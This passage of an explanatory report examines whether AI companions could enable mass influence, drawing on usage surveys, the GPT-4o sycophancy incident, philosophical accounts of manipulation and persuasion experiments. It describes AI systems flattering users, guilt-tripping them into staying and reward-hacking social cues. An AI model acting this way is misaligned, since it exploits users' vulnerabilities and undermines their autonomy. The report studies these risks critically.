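# Emotionally attuned AI companions and agents as a means of mass influence

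## What emotionally attuned AI is and why people fear mass influence

Emotionally attuned AI is software that infers how a person feels and adapts its replies accordingly. Most of it today takes the form of chatbots, which many people now talk to much as they would to a friend, a partner or a counsellor. An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to any system that gives a person companionship, whatever its designer intended.

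AI companions comfort many of the people who use them, and the qualities that make them comforting also make people worry about mass influence. A companion has a record of what troubles its user, seems to understand, and is available every evening. One company may run the companions of millions of people. If someone used that position to change what those people believe or do, they might influence more people than any human confidant ever has. Whether this could happen depends on several separate questions, some of which researchers have tested well and others hardly at all.

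### The systems and their parts

Some companies sell AI products made specifically for companionship. Replika, Character.AI and XiaoIce each had millions of active users when Knox and colleagues wrote. Character.AI users can make their own characters or choose ones that other users have made, including romantic partners, mentors and therapists. Meta lets people create and talk to AI characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Curio sells stuffed animals that talk to children as young as three.

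General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the other large group. Their makers offer them mainly as assistants for work, study and search, but people also talk to them about their personal troubles.

Agents are systems that can take actions as well as answer. An agent might send the first message of the day, or search, book and buy on someone's behalf. The line between agents and chatbots is blurry. Meta trained its characters to choose when a picture would enliven a chat, a very small step towards agency. For influence, the important difference is that an agent can start a conversation, whereas an ordinary chatbot only replies.

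All of these run on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own the model has no fixed character and no history with anyone. The persona comes from written instructions. On Character.AI, for example, a creator supplies a name, a personality and some guidelines for behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Meta developed the models behind its characters, describes the input as three pieces of text in sequence: the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the model; the character's own instructions; and the conversation so far. Users don't normally see the system prompt. The operator (whoever sets a system's aims, whether its developer, its owner, a paying client, a state or a criminal) can rewrite it without changing anything else.

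To give a companion memory, the product stores earlier chats, or notes on them, and feeds the relevant parts back into the model's input. The companion can then ask about a user's sick mother a month after the user mentioned her.

The last ingredient is training on approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training loop, in which developers prompt the model, score its responses, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores can reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, but also whether users liked it.

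Meta's explicit goal was engagement. Annotators picked the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained a second model, the reward model, to give every reply a score *r* that fitted their choices. The predicted probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is σ(*r*A − *r*B), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for A gives about 88%. Meta then trained the chat model to write replies that score highly. Other models predicted whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and Meta used those predictions to help select training examples.

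Seven of the eight models that Meta released between July 2024 and April 2025 raised engagement, and the best raised how much active users engaged by 19.4%. The reward model scored the exception's user conversations unusually high, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, so developers cannot raise engagement at will.

This process is meant to produce conversations that people enjoy and continue, not to change anyone's opinions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers typically train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months.

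### How many people use AI this way

In the largest recent survey, Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab questioned about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and the most common rating in most countries was "medium".

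About 93% of Gallup's respondents also had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if all of the remaining 7% used AI as a companion, they would make up only about a fifth of companion users. Some isolated people in this age group have a chatbot as their only friend, but they are not typical companion users.

The headline figure is the same among British adults. Kirk and colleagues surveyed a sample of 2,028 people that matched the UK census profile, and 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of the users (68%) had turned to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and 5% to AI designed for companionship.

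American figures range more widely, mainly because pollsters ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that in a February 2026 survey, 10% of US adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The figure for emotional support was twice as high among adults under 30, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gave a figure of 27% of adult internet users, but its definition included anyone who had used a chatbot for their own amusement or for advice on personal matters.

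The narrow questions may miss people too. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% used words like "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" in their own descriptions of the chatbot. Many people who wouldn't select "companionship" in a survey seem to have something close to it. For mass influence, though, the weekly and daily figures are probably a better guide than the 33%, because someone who tried a companion once months ago can't be reached through it today.

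### From product to infrastructure

People who worry about AI companions sometimes call them infrastructure for influence. The word "infrastructure" is useful if it means a combination of wide reach, lasting access to the same people, and an aim that someone can change centrally. A widely used companion might have all three. A television network has wide reach and a centrally set aim but cannot remember viewers or reply to them, while a close friend has only lasting access.

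On reach, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, counting all purposes. On lasting access, 73% of the companion users in the Elon University poll used chatbots at least a few times a week, and 39% had told an AI things they would not tell other people. Eleven percent of these companion users had used AI to explore whom or what to vote for, which is roughly 3% of American adults who are online, or several million people.

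The clearest example of central change was an accident. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. A small group of users had tried the new version before the release and seemed to like it, but it was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Late on Sunday 27 April, staff edited the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day they began restoring the older version, which took about 24 hours.

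So a single company accidentally changed how a confidant behaved toward all its users in about two days, and then changed it back. OpenAI later wrote of "so many people depending on a single system for guidance". The fault came to light within days, which is mildly reassuring. But gushing flattery is easy to spot, and people might miss a slight, steady tilt on one political question.

"A single system" overstates how concentrated the market is. In the Elon poll, 83% of companion users had used ChatGPT in the past six months, but 64% had used Google's Gemini, and nearly half regularly used two or more chatbots. A handful of firms share these users and together reach nearly all of them.

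Knox and colleagues raise a slower version of the concern, which does not require a sudden change of aim. Friends and family pass on the influence of hundreds of people a person never meets. If companions take over part of that role, a growing share of the social influence on people comes from AI systems rather than other humans. Knox and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and do not test it.

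### The argument in six premises

Laid out step by step, the worry runs as follows.

1. Conversation with AI changes what people believe and do.
2. Rapport (a person's sense of being liked and understood) and the reading of emotions strengthen this effect.
3. Attachment keeps people talking to the same system.
4. Someone can redirect a system that people already trust towards an aim they did not choose.
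5. The effects reach groups and whole populations.
6. Safeguards do not prevent it.

Therefore, emotionally attuned AI could give someone a means of mass influence.

The conclusion requires premises 1, 4, 5 and 6. If talking with AI did not change people's beliefs or actions, an operator would gain nothing by redirecting it. If nobody could redirect a companion, or if safeguards reliably stopped those who tried, the companion could still influence people, but nobody could use that influence. If premise 5 were false, the harm would be limited to individuals. It could still be grave, but it would resemble fraud or bad medical advice more than mass influence.

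Premises 2 and 3 are instead the reasons for singling out *emotionally attuned* systems. Without both, the argument would still apply to chatbots in general, since a cold and formal model might argue well enough to change opinions. Either premise is enough to justify the narrower focus. Rapport might not make a given conversation more persuasive, but it could still matter because an attached user comes back for hundreds more.

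Premises 4 and 5 are less clear than they seem. Premise 4 assumes that an operator influences people on purpose, but in the GPT-4o episode the influence came from a training mistake. Similar mistakes could move a great many people in a direction nobody chose, which is a real danger, but nobody would be using the AI as a means of influence. Premise 5 covers two quite different outcomes. Many separate individuals could each shift a little, or an outside operator could gain lasting control over a community's shared beliefs, norms or decisions, which is group capture. Evidence that individuals shift does not show that group capture is possible, because group capture requires much more, perhaps including AI swarms, in which many AI-run personas pursue a shared aim.

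The four necessary premises are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities doesn't give the chance that all four are true. The more persuasive AI is, the more reason somebody has to redirect it, so evidence for premise 1 lends some support to premise 4. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and multiplied would get about 41%, which ignores this link. A yes-or-no probability also leaves out the size of the effect, which is most of what one would want to know, since premise 1 is true whether the shift is one point or twenty.

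### How to read the experiments

In Gallup's data, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but surveys seldom show why two things are correlated. According to Gault, Gallup's researchers warned that lonely people may seek out AI, that AI may affect their social lives, or that something else may explain both.

Random assignment avoids this problem. Researchers assign people to treatments at random, so that with enough people the groups start out alike on average, in loneliness and everything else. If the groups later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment caused the difference. The comparison group is called the control group, and what its members did affects what the result means. In a persuasion study, they might chat with an AI about something unrelated. In one of their main comparisons, Kirk and colleagues compared people who talked with warm, relationship-seeking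 versions of a model (versions that act to form a social bond) with people who talked with cold, formal versions. That comparison shows the effect of warmth, but not what would have happened with no AI at all.

Participants usually answer on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how much they agree with a statement, and researchers report the difference between groups in percentage points. In the Kirk study, people rated the warm versions 7.40 points more engaging than the cold ones. If the cold versions scored 50, the warm ones would score 57.4. That is a relative increase of 14.8%, which sounds about twice as large. Meta's 19.4% is also a relative figure, so it isn't directly comparable to a difference in points.

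The 95% confidence interval, which expresses the uncertainty in an estimate, ran from 5.35 to 9.45 points for engagement. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference. For helpfulness, the estimate was 0.22 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 2.29. Because that interval includes zero, the data do not establish whether warmth changed how helpful people found the model, but they make an average effect much larger than two points in either direction unlikely.

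An average also doesn't show how many people moved. A mean shift of five points may come from everyone moving by five, or from one person in ten moving by fifty while the rest don't move at all. In an election, the first might change very few votes, while the second could change a tenth of them.

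## How support differs from persuasion and manipulation

Good arguments and lies can both shift opinion by five points. Whether a companion has helped its user or taken advantage of her depends on how it influenced her and for whose benefit, not on the size of the shift. Most of the concepts for judging this come from philosophers who were thinking about friends, doctors and advertisers, so they need testing before anyone applies them to chatbots.

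### The basic terms

Support is help with something a person already feels or wants. A companion supports its user when it listens to her complain about her boss or helps her prepare for a conversation she dreads. Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether fairly or unfairly. The two often overlap, as when a friend comforts someone who is worried about a symptom and talks them into seeing a doctor. Companions should therefore be judged on whether their influence is fair, rather than on whether they influence people at all.

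Rational persuasion is the clearest example of fair influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly by Google researchers, defines it as convincing people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, exploiting a weakness or getting round their judgement. Deception, which means causing a false belief, is only one way to manipulate, since someone can exploit a person's fear of being alone without saying anything untrue. Coercion removes a person's reasonable alternatives, usually with a threat, and the victim usually knows it is happening, as in a mugging.

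Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, so he doesn't count manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Real conversations often mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

### Four accounts of manipulation

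The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that hardly anything people call manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would, if it worked as well as people imagine, but someone on the receiving end of a guilt trip does deliberate. Defining manipulation as any non-rational influence would cover far too much. A person who dresses up for a first date gives almost no evidence of what they are usually like, yet nobody thinks they are manipulating anyone. Some philosophers now say that manipulators subvert reasoning instead of bypassing it. On Massimo Renzo's version, they use a person's own ability to respond to reasons to make it go wrong. That fits the guilt trip better, although philosophers still have to settle which reasons count: the person's interests, her moral duties, or whatever she herself believes.

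Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as something close to trickery. On this account, to manipulate someone is to try to move one of three "levers" (beliefs, desires and emotions) away from its ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters.

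This explains how a true statement can manipulate. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, to make her anxious enough to give in. A companion that stores what its user tells it would have many facts it could use in this way.

Nagging is a problem for the trickery account. A parent may finally buy a phone after a teenager asks forty times, without having formed a false belief or an unfitting emotion. Noggle has more recently replied that people who yield to pressure act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Perhaps they often do, but a parent might sensibly decide that some peace is worth the price of a phone. Another question is whose ideals count. In the 1996 version, manipulators try to induce what they regard as a faulty attitude, so a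 father who tries to make his daughter feel guilty isn't manipulating her if he sincerely thinks she should. For AI, it seems easier to ask whether the attitude really is faulty than what a language model regards as the proper emotion.

The most influential account of manipulation in writing about technology is the hidden-influence view. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if its target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. This explains why people who discover they were manipulated say they feel played. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) still uses this view, defining AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user.

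Yet some manipulation happens in plain sight. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows the case of a man who wants a promotion and tries to make his rival, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, all without hiding why. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation succeeds only while the target is unaware of it, and they suspect that open temptation like this is usually a failed attempt at covert manipulation. Klenk thinks manipulation depends on the manipulator's conduct rather than the target's awareness, so a salesman who appeals to a car buyer's pride has acted manipulatively even if the buyer sees through it.

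Klenk seems to be right that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. Concealment still deserves special attention when many people are involved, because nobody can resist or complain about an influence they haven't noticed.

Finally, some manipulation works through pressure. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. The doctor has made refusing unpleasant, though not unpleasant enough to count as coercion. But manipulation doesn't always involve pressure. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago leaves a handkerchief where it will mislead Othello, without pressuring him. Nor is pressure always manipulative. A gym that openly charges members for missed classes pressures them to attend, but few would call that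 manipulation.

One response is to join the accounts of manipulation with an "or". Joel Rudinow did so in 1978, defining manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and the definition used here is of the same type. Such definitions cover the examples well but don't explain what they have in common. Shlomo Cohen argues that they share no common feature, and that influences resemble the clearest cases of manipulation to a greater or lesser degree. An approximate definition is probably good enough for designing tests and rules. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks that even a legal right against manipulation could rest on one.

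### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that influence can cause. Process harm occurs when the influence bypasses or exploits a person's decision-making, even if the result is good. Outcome harm is harm that follows from the changed belief or action. On their view, manipulation always involves process harm and may also cause outcome harm. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still cause outcome harm. For example, an AI might give someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder.

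They focus on process rather than outcomes for three reasons. Outcomes depend heavily on the individual. Advice to count calories can help one person but endanger another who is already underweight. It is also hard to trace what caused an outcome once people have left the conversation, whereas a developer can inspect the conversation itself. And people agree more readily that manipulation is wrong than that a particular outcome is bad.

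Their further claim, that manipulated people tend to make worse choices, needs evidence, because manipulators sometimes steer people towards things that are good for them. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, similarly argues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so researchers have to show a loss of autonomy rather than infer it from the manipulation.

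Rapport is hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation, because people listen more readily to someone they like, whether that person offers sound arguments or tricks. El-Sayed and colleagues see some process risk in the rapport itself, because an AI that behaves as though it cares may give a false impression that it has feelings. They are less concerned about personalisation. Choosing arguments that bear on someone's life can be part of reasoning with them properly, although knowing about their life also makes fearmongering more effective.

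### Socioaffective alignment

Both kinds of harm are easiest to assess when a person has settled wishes that an AI either respects or doesn't, but months with a companion may change those wishes. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Developers specify what people want, then use feedback to check whether the system delivers it. Both steps treat human preferences as fixed and independent of the system. Neither assumption holds in a close relationship, because the companion can affect both what the user wants and how favourably she rates the companion.

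Socioaffective alignment means aligning an AI with human goals while taking this mutual influence into account. Kirk and colleagues call its failure social reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system scores well in a way its designers didn't want, as when a cleaning robot knocks over vases to have more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI earns short-term rewards, such as longer chats or better ratings, by using social cues to shape a person's preferences and perceptions at the expense of their long-term well-being.

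The idea doesn't tell designers which goals to serve. Kirk and colleagues describe three conflicts within the user that designers have to face. A user may want comfort tonight but also want to become more capable. She may welcome guidance but want her choices to remain her own. She may enjoy the companion but need human company that it could displace. For such conflicts, Kirk and colleagues look to what users would endorse on reflection if they understood how the relationship worked.

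Asking whether a user endorses a companion's influence helps distinguish support from manipulation, but a companion that can change her preferences might also change what she endorses. If she has gradually come to prefer a chatbot to her friends, her approval could mean that the relationship suits her or that it has changed her standards. Good friendships change people's minds too, so the change alone doesn't show whether the companion supported or manipulated her.

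### Five cases

Suppose a companion urges its user to take medicine her doctor has prescribed. If it reminds her of the time, explains what the drug does and suggests calling the doctor about side effects, it is offering both support and rational persuasion. If it adds that it will be terribly disappointed in her if she doesn't take it, it is manipulating her, like the doctor in the 1986 example. She takes the same pill either way, so we can't distinguish the two by their outcome. Many people would tolerate some pressure for the sake of her health, and most philosophers think a good enough reason can outweigh the wrong of manipulating someone, but it would still be better to avoid it. Fair persuasion can also lead to a bad result, since the companion may not know that she has started to react badly to the drug.

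Suppose a companion tells its user it will be lonely when she leaves. Something like this already happens. Replika users have described guilt about "abandoning" their companions, and Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions that say they are hurt by, or afraid of, the user leaving. How often companions do this, and whether it keeps people talking, needs to be measured. On Noggle's account, this is fairly clearly manipulation if the companion feels nothing, because it invites sympathy that doesn't fit the facts. But many users know they are talking to software and feel guilty anyway. The pressure account covers them better, because the companion's words make leaving emotionally harder. That pressure would remain even if some future system really were lonely. A human friend who says "I'll miss you" is usually just being honest, but saying it every time someone starts to leave puts pressure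 on them to stay.

The view that manipulation is hidden influence has trouble explaining a companion's plea for a user to stay, because the plea is open. But the reason for it may be hidden, if the company earns more when people stay.

A companion that voices a political view when asked seems much less worrying. People ask their friends how they are voting, and an honest answer with reasons is among the fairest forms of influence. But the companion's answer comes from training and from instructions that the user can't see. If the operator has secretly written a preference into those instructions, the user mistakes a third party's message for a confidant's opinion. The companion could also mislead her without false statements, by leaving out the facts on one side, or it could mirror her views. El-Sayed and colleagues describe an assistant that learns its user doubts that humans cause climate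 change and then shows less that would challenge the doubt.

The companion paid to recommend a product is the simplest case to improve, because disclosure tells the user that she is getting an advertisement and not a friend's advice. Disclosure isn't enough, though, because timing also matters. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents, which described an ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure, "stressed" or "useless"; Facebook said it had never used this to target advertising at them. A companion may not have to detect such feelings, because its user tells it about them. If she says she hates her body and the companion recommends a diet product ten minutes later, it exploits a weakness even if it discloses the sponsorship.

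The last companion encourages its user to see her friends, but its developer has tuned it to maximise time in the app. Taken alone, the encouragement is good advice and isn't wrong under any of the accounts. The tuning might not harm this conversation, or it might even favour such warm advice, because people return to a companion they trust. The harm would appear elsewhere, perhaps when the companion asks a fascinating question just as she is about to go out. Knox and colleagues distinguish serving what someone wants at the moment from serving what she wants to want, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but also wants to quit. Tuning for time in the app favours serving the first, even in a companion that encourages the second. One can judge such a companion only over weeks, by whether she sees her friends.

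### Does manipulation need an intention?

In the last case, perhaps nobody decided that the companion should delay its user. The GPT-4o update also produced flattery on a huge scale, although OpenAI hadn't intended this. If manipulation requires intent, neither case would count as manipulation.

There is a good argument that manipulation requires intention. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* describes a man called Daniel, who feels a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship after another person unintentionally triggers it. The desire bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him. Without some requirement of intention, it seems, every song or smell that stirs a craving would count as manipulation. Intention also matters because calling something manipulation normally accuses someone, and how much we blame them depends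 partly on what they intended.

People can also manipulate without fully meaning to, as small children do. The philosopher Kate Manne imagines a woman who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aims to get someone to do something and is reckless about how. Klenk similarly defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the influencer wants a certain response and doesn't care whether the method reveals any reasons for it. His definition is broad, and he accepts that parents often permissibly manipulate young children. But it fits a company that tells a system to raise engagement without asking how the system will do it.

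Training can produce such behaviour in at least two ways, according to Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation to imitate. Training on feedback can also reward it. Carroll and colleagues represent this with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system has an incentive to influence a person if a path runs from its action, through the person's state, to its reward. For a companion, that might be:

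sad farewell → user feels guilty → user stays → higher score

A system may have an incentive to influence people but not act on it, because it may never learn how during training. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat intent as a separate question. They attribute intent to a system if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts. For example, if sad farewells stopped keeping people in the conversation and the companion switched to cliffhangers, planning would seem more likely. Intent remains hard to establish for a language model because researchers can't directly observe what it predicts or aims at.

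One could call an influence manipulative if it exploits a weakness and exists because it does so, whether a person or a training process selected it. This definition may account for both Daniel's case and the companion's. The effect on Daniel doesn't explain why the other person behaved as they did. In training on engagement, the effect on users does explain the behaviour, because replies that keep people talking score higher and so become more common. The definition wouldn't cover a guilt trip that a model had merely copied from human writing, although the user would feel the same pull.

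Responsibility is a separate matter. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking for intention in the designers, the product's purpose or the user, or else relying on foreseeable effects, as the law of negligence does. A developer who couldn't have known about the sad farewells is less responsible than one who read the complaints and kept the farewells because revenue was up, though the difference hardly matters to the user. Kirk and colleagues suggest that social reward hacking may be most worrying when nobody intends it, because people at least know to guard against those who mean them harm.

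### Working criteria

No single account survives all the examples, but each contributes something that one can check in a real product. Together they give five questions.

1. Whose aim does the influence serve: the user's own, or that of the operator or someone who pays?
2. Does the user know about that aim?
3. Does the influence exploit a weakness, such as loneliness, fear or a bad night?
4. Can the user refuse, and leave, without guilt or some other penalty?
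5. Would the user endorse the influence on learning how it worked and why?

None of these questions is decisive alone. The man who tempts his colleague to drink, for example, is completely open about his aim. A companion that nags its user about her medicine may serve her aims and still make refusal unpleasant. Nearly every business has its own aims, so a paid recommendation isn't manipulative merely because somebody profits. The more questions get a bad answer, the closer an influence comes to clear manipulation. Most of the answers are bad when a companion tuned to keep people in the app pleads loneliness, while a labelled advertisement shown at a neutral moment gets at most one bad answer.

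The fifth question is the hardest to ask fairly, because the companion may have shaped the answer. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who fell in love with an AI and later compared the experience to having his mind hacked. During the relationship, he might have said he had never been happier. It makes sense to also ask people before they start using a companion and after some time away from it, and to be suspicious if the only people who approve are those still talking to it every night.

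## How far a conversation with an AI changes beliefs and actions

Conversation with AI changes what people believe and do. This is the first of the argument's six premises, and researchers have probably tested it more thoroughly than the others. In the main experiments, a political conversation of roughly ten minutes moved people's average opinion by about 4 to 16 points on a 100-point scale, though most of that shift faded over the following months. AI can also get people to sign petitions and give money, but the arguments that change the most minds don't produce the most action.

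These experiments used ordinary chatbots that researchers had told to persuade strangers. No participant was talking to a companion they had known for months, so the results show how persuasive AI can be without that advantage.

### What makes an AI more persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led three of the main studies with different colleagues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, December 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after chatting with a model that argued for one side, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

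A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points more than a 200-word message by the same model, which moved readers 6.9 points.

Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Among commercial models, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

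Those two versions differed in their post-training, the further training that developers give a model once it has learned to continue text. The researchers tried two kinds of post-training aimed at persuasion. Teaching models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. The other method used a reward model, as Meta did for engagement, but this one predicted how far a reply would change the person's mind. For each turn, the system drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one that the reward model scored highest. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely available models had averaged.

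One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, is very small by current standards. According to an earlier version of the paper, its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So a group with little money could build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model from the year before, without any developer's safeguards.

The AI's instructions also affected how far it moved people. The researchers compared eight, including instructions to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or use "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks open questions and listens. Telling the AI to give facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than that basic instruction.

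Personalisation had the smallest effect. Some models received a participant's starting opinion and written reasons for it, and some also used nine facts such as age and party. This added 0.43 points on average, and no version added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are evidence against the popular idea that an AI persuades people by knowing who they are. But a few survey answers contain far less than a companion learns in a year, and they include little about what a person fears or is ashamed of.

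The researchers estimated that combining the best model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

### Elections and advertisements

People hold many of their policy opinions loosely, so a presidential election is a harder test. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Hause Lin and colleagues describe experiments they ran during the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the chatbot slightly strengthened the views of people who already favoured its candidate and had more effect on those who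 didn't, and the results in Canada and Poland were similar.

After a conversation of about six minutes, a chatbot arguing for Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, put this at roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. It is well under half the typical effect on a policy question, perhaps because people have firmer views about candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which could have made them more guarded or more obliging.

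Comparing a chatbot with advertisements from earlier experiments is risky, because the people and the circumstances differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, made the comparison within one experiment. They randomly assigned Americans to chat with one of four models, to watch a campaign-style video of 30 to 60 seconds, or to watch something unrelated. The issue was whether immigrants without legal status should pay the lower college fees that states offer their residents. The video raised the share of people who supported this by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. (These figures count people who ended up as supporters, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.)

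The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but their video failed to load. They instead used an estimate from an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the samples, and the chatbots again had the larger effect, 13.6 points to 5.9. The direct comparison therefore covers only one issue. The chatbot conversations also lasted longer than the video, typically with seven exchanges and about 600 words, so part of the chatbots' larger effect may come from holding people's attention for longer.

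In a second experiment with models from late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive on both issues and Grok 4 was the least. The models nearly always argued for the side they were given, but Claude once declined and discussed both sides instead.

### AI against human experts

Campaigns and charities already hire people to persuade, but until recently nobody knew how AI compared with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in a contest spanning four experiments and 18,978 conversations. Participants exchanged typed messages with either an AI or a human, without being told which. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy proposals, which the debaters in the contest had picked as the ones they could argue best. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000.

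The table gives each group's effect in points, relative to people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Three weeks' notice and about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
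| 19 professional canvassers | One week's notice; typically about 10,000 conversations over a career | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Besides these averages, the researchers estimated a separate effect for each tournament winner, debater, canvasser and ordinary person, and none was reliably larger than the AI's. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

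Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

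In the first round, debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

The AI's advantage over champion debaters seems to come from saying much more in the same number of turns, not from arguing better word for word. A companion that writes short, chatty messages would lose this advantage, but even without it the AI moved people by nearly 10 points, as much as some of the world's best debaters did after weeks of preparation.

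The contest covered only typed conversations between strangers. Canvassers may well do better in person, and the researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so nobody could use prepared text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. AI's ability to replace a friend's influence may therefore be limited, although an AI might itself become something like a trusted friend.

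### Claim density

The usual explanation for these results is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims made in a conversation, such as "Rents in this city rose 8% last year." The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed.

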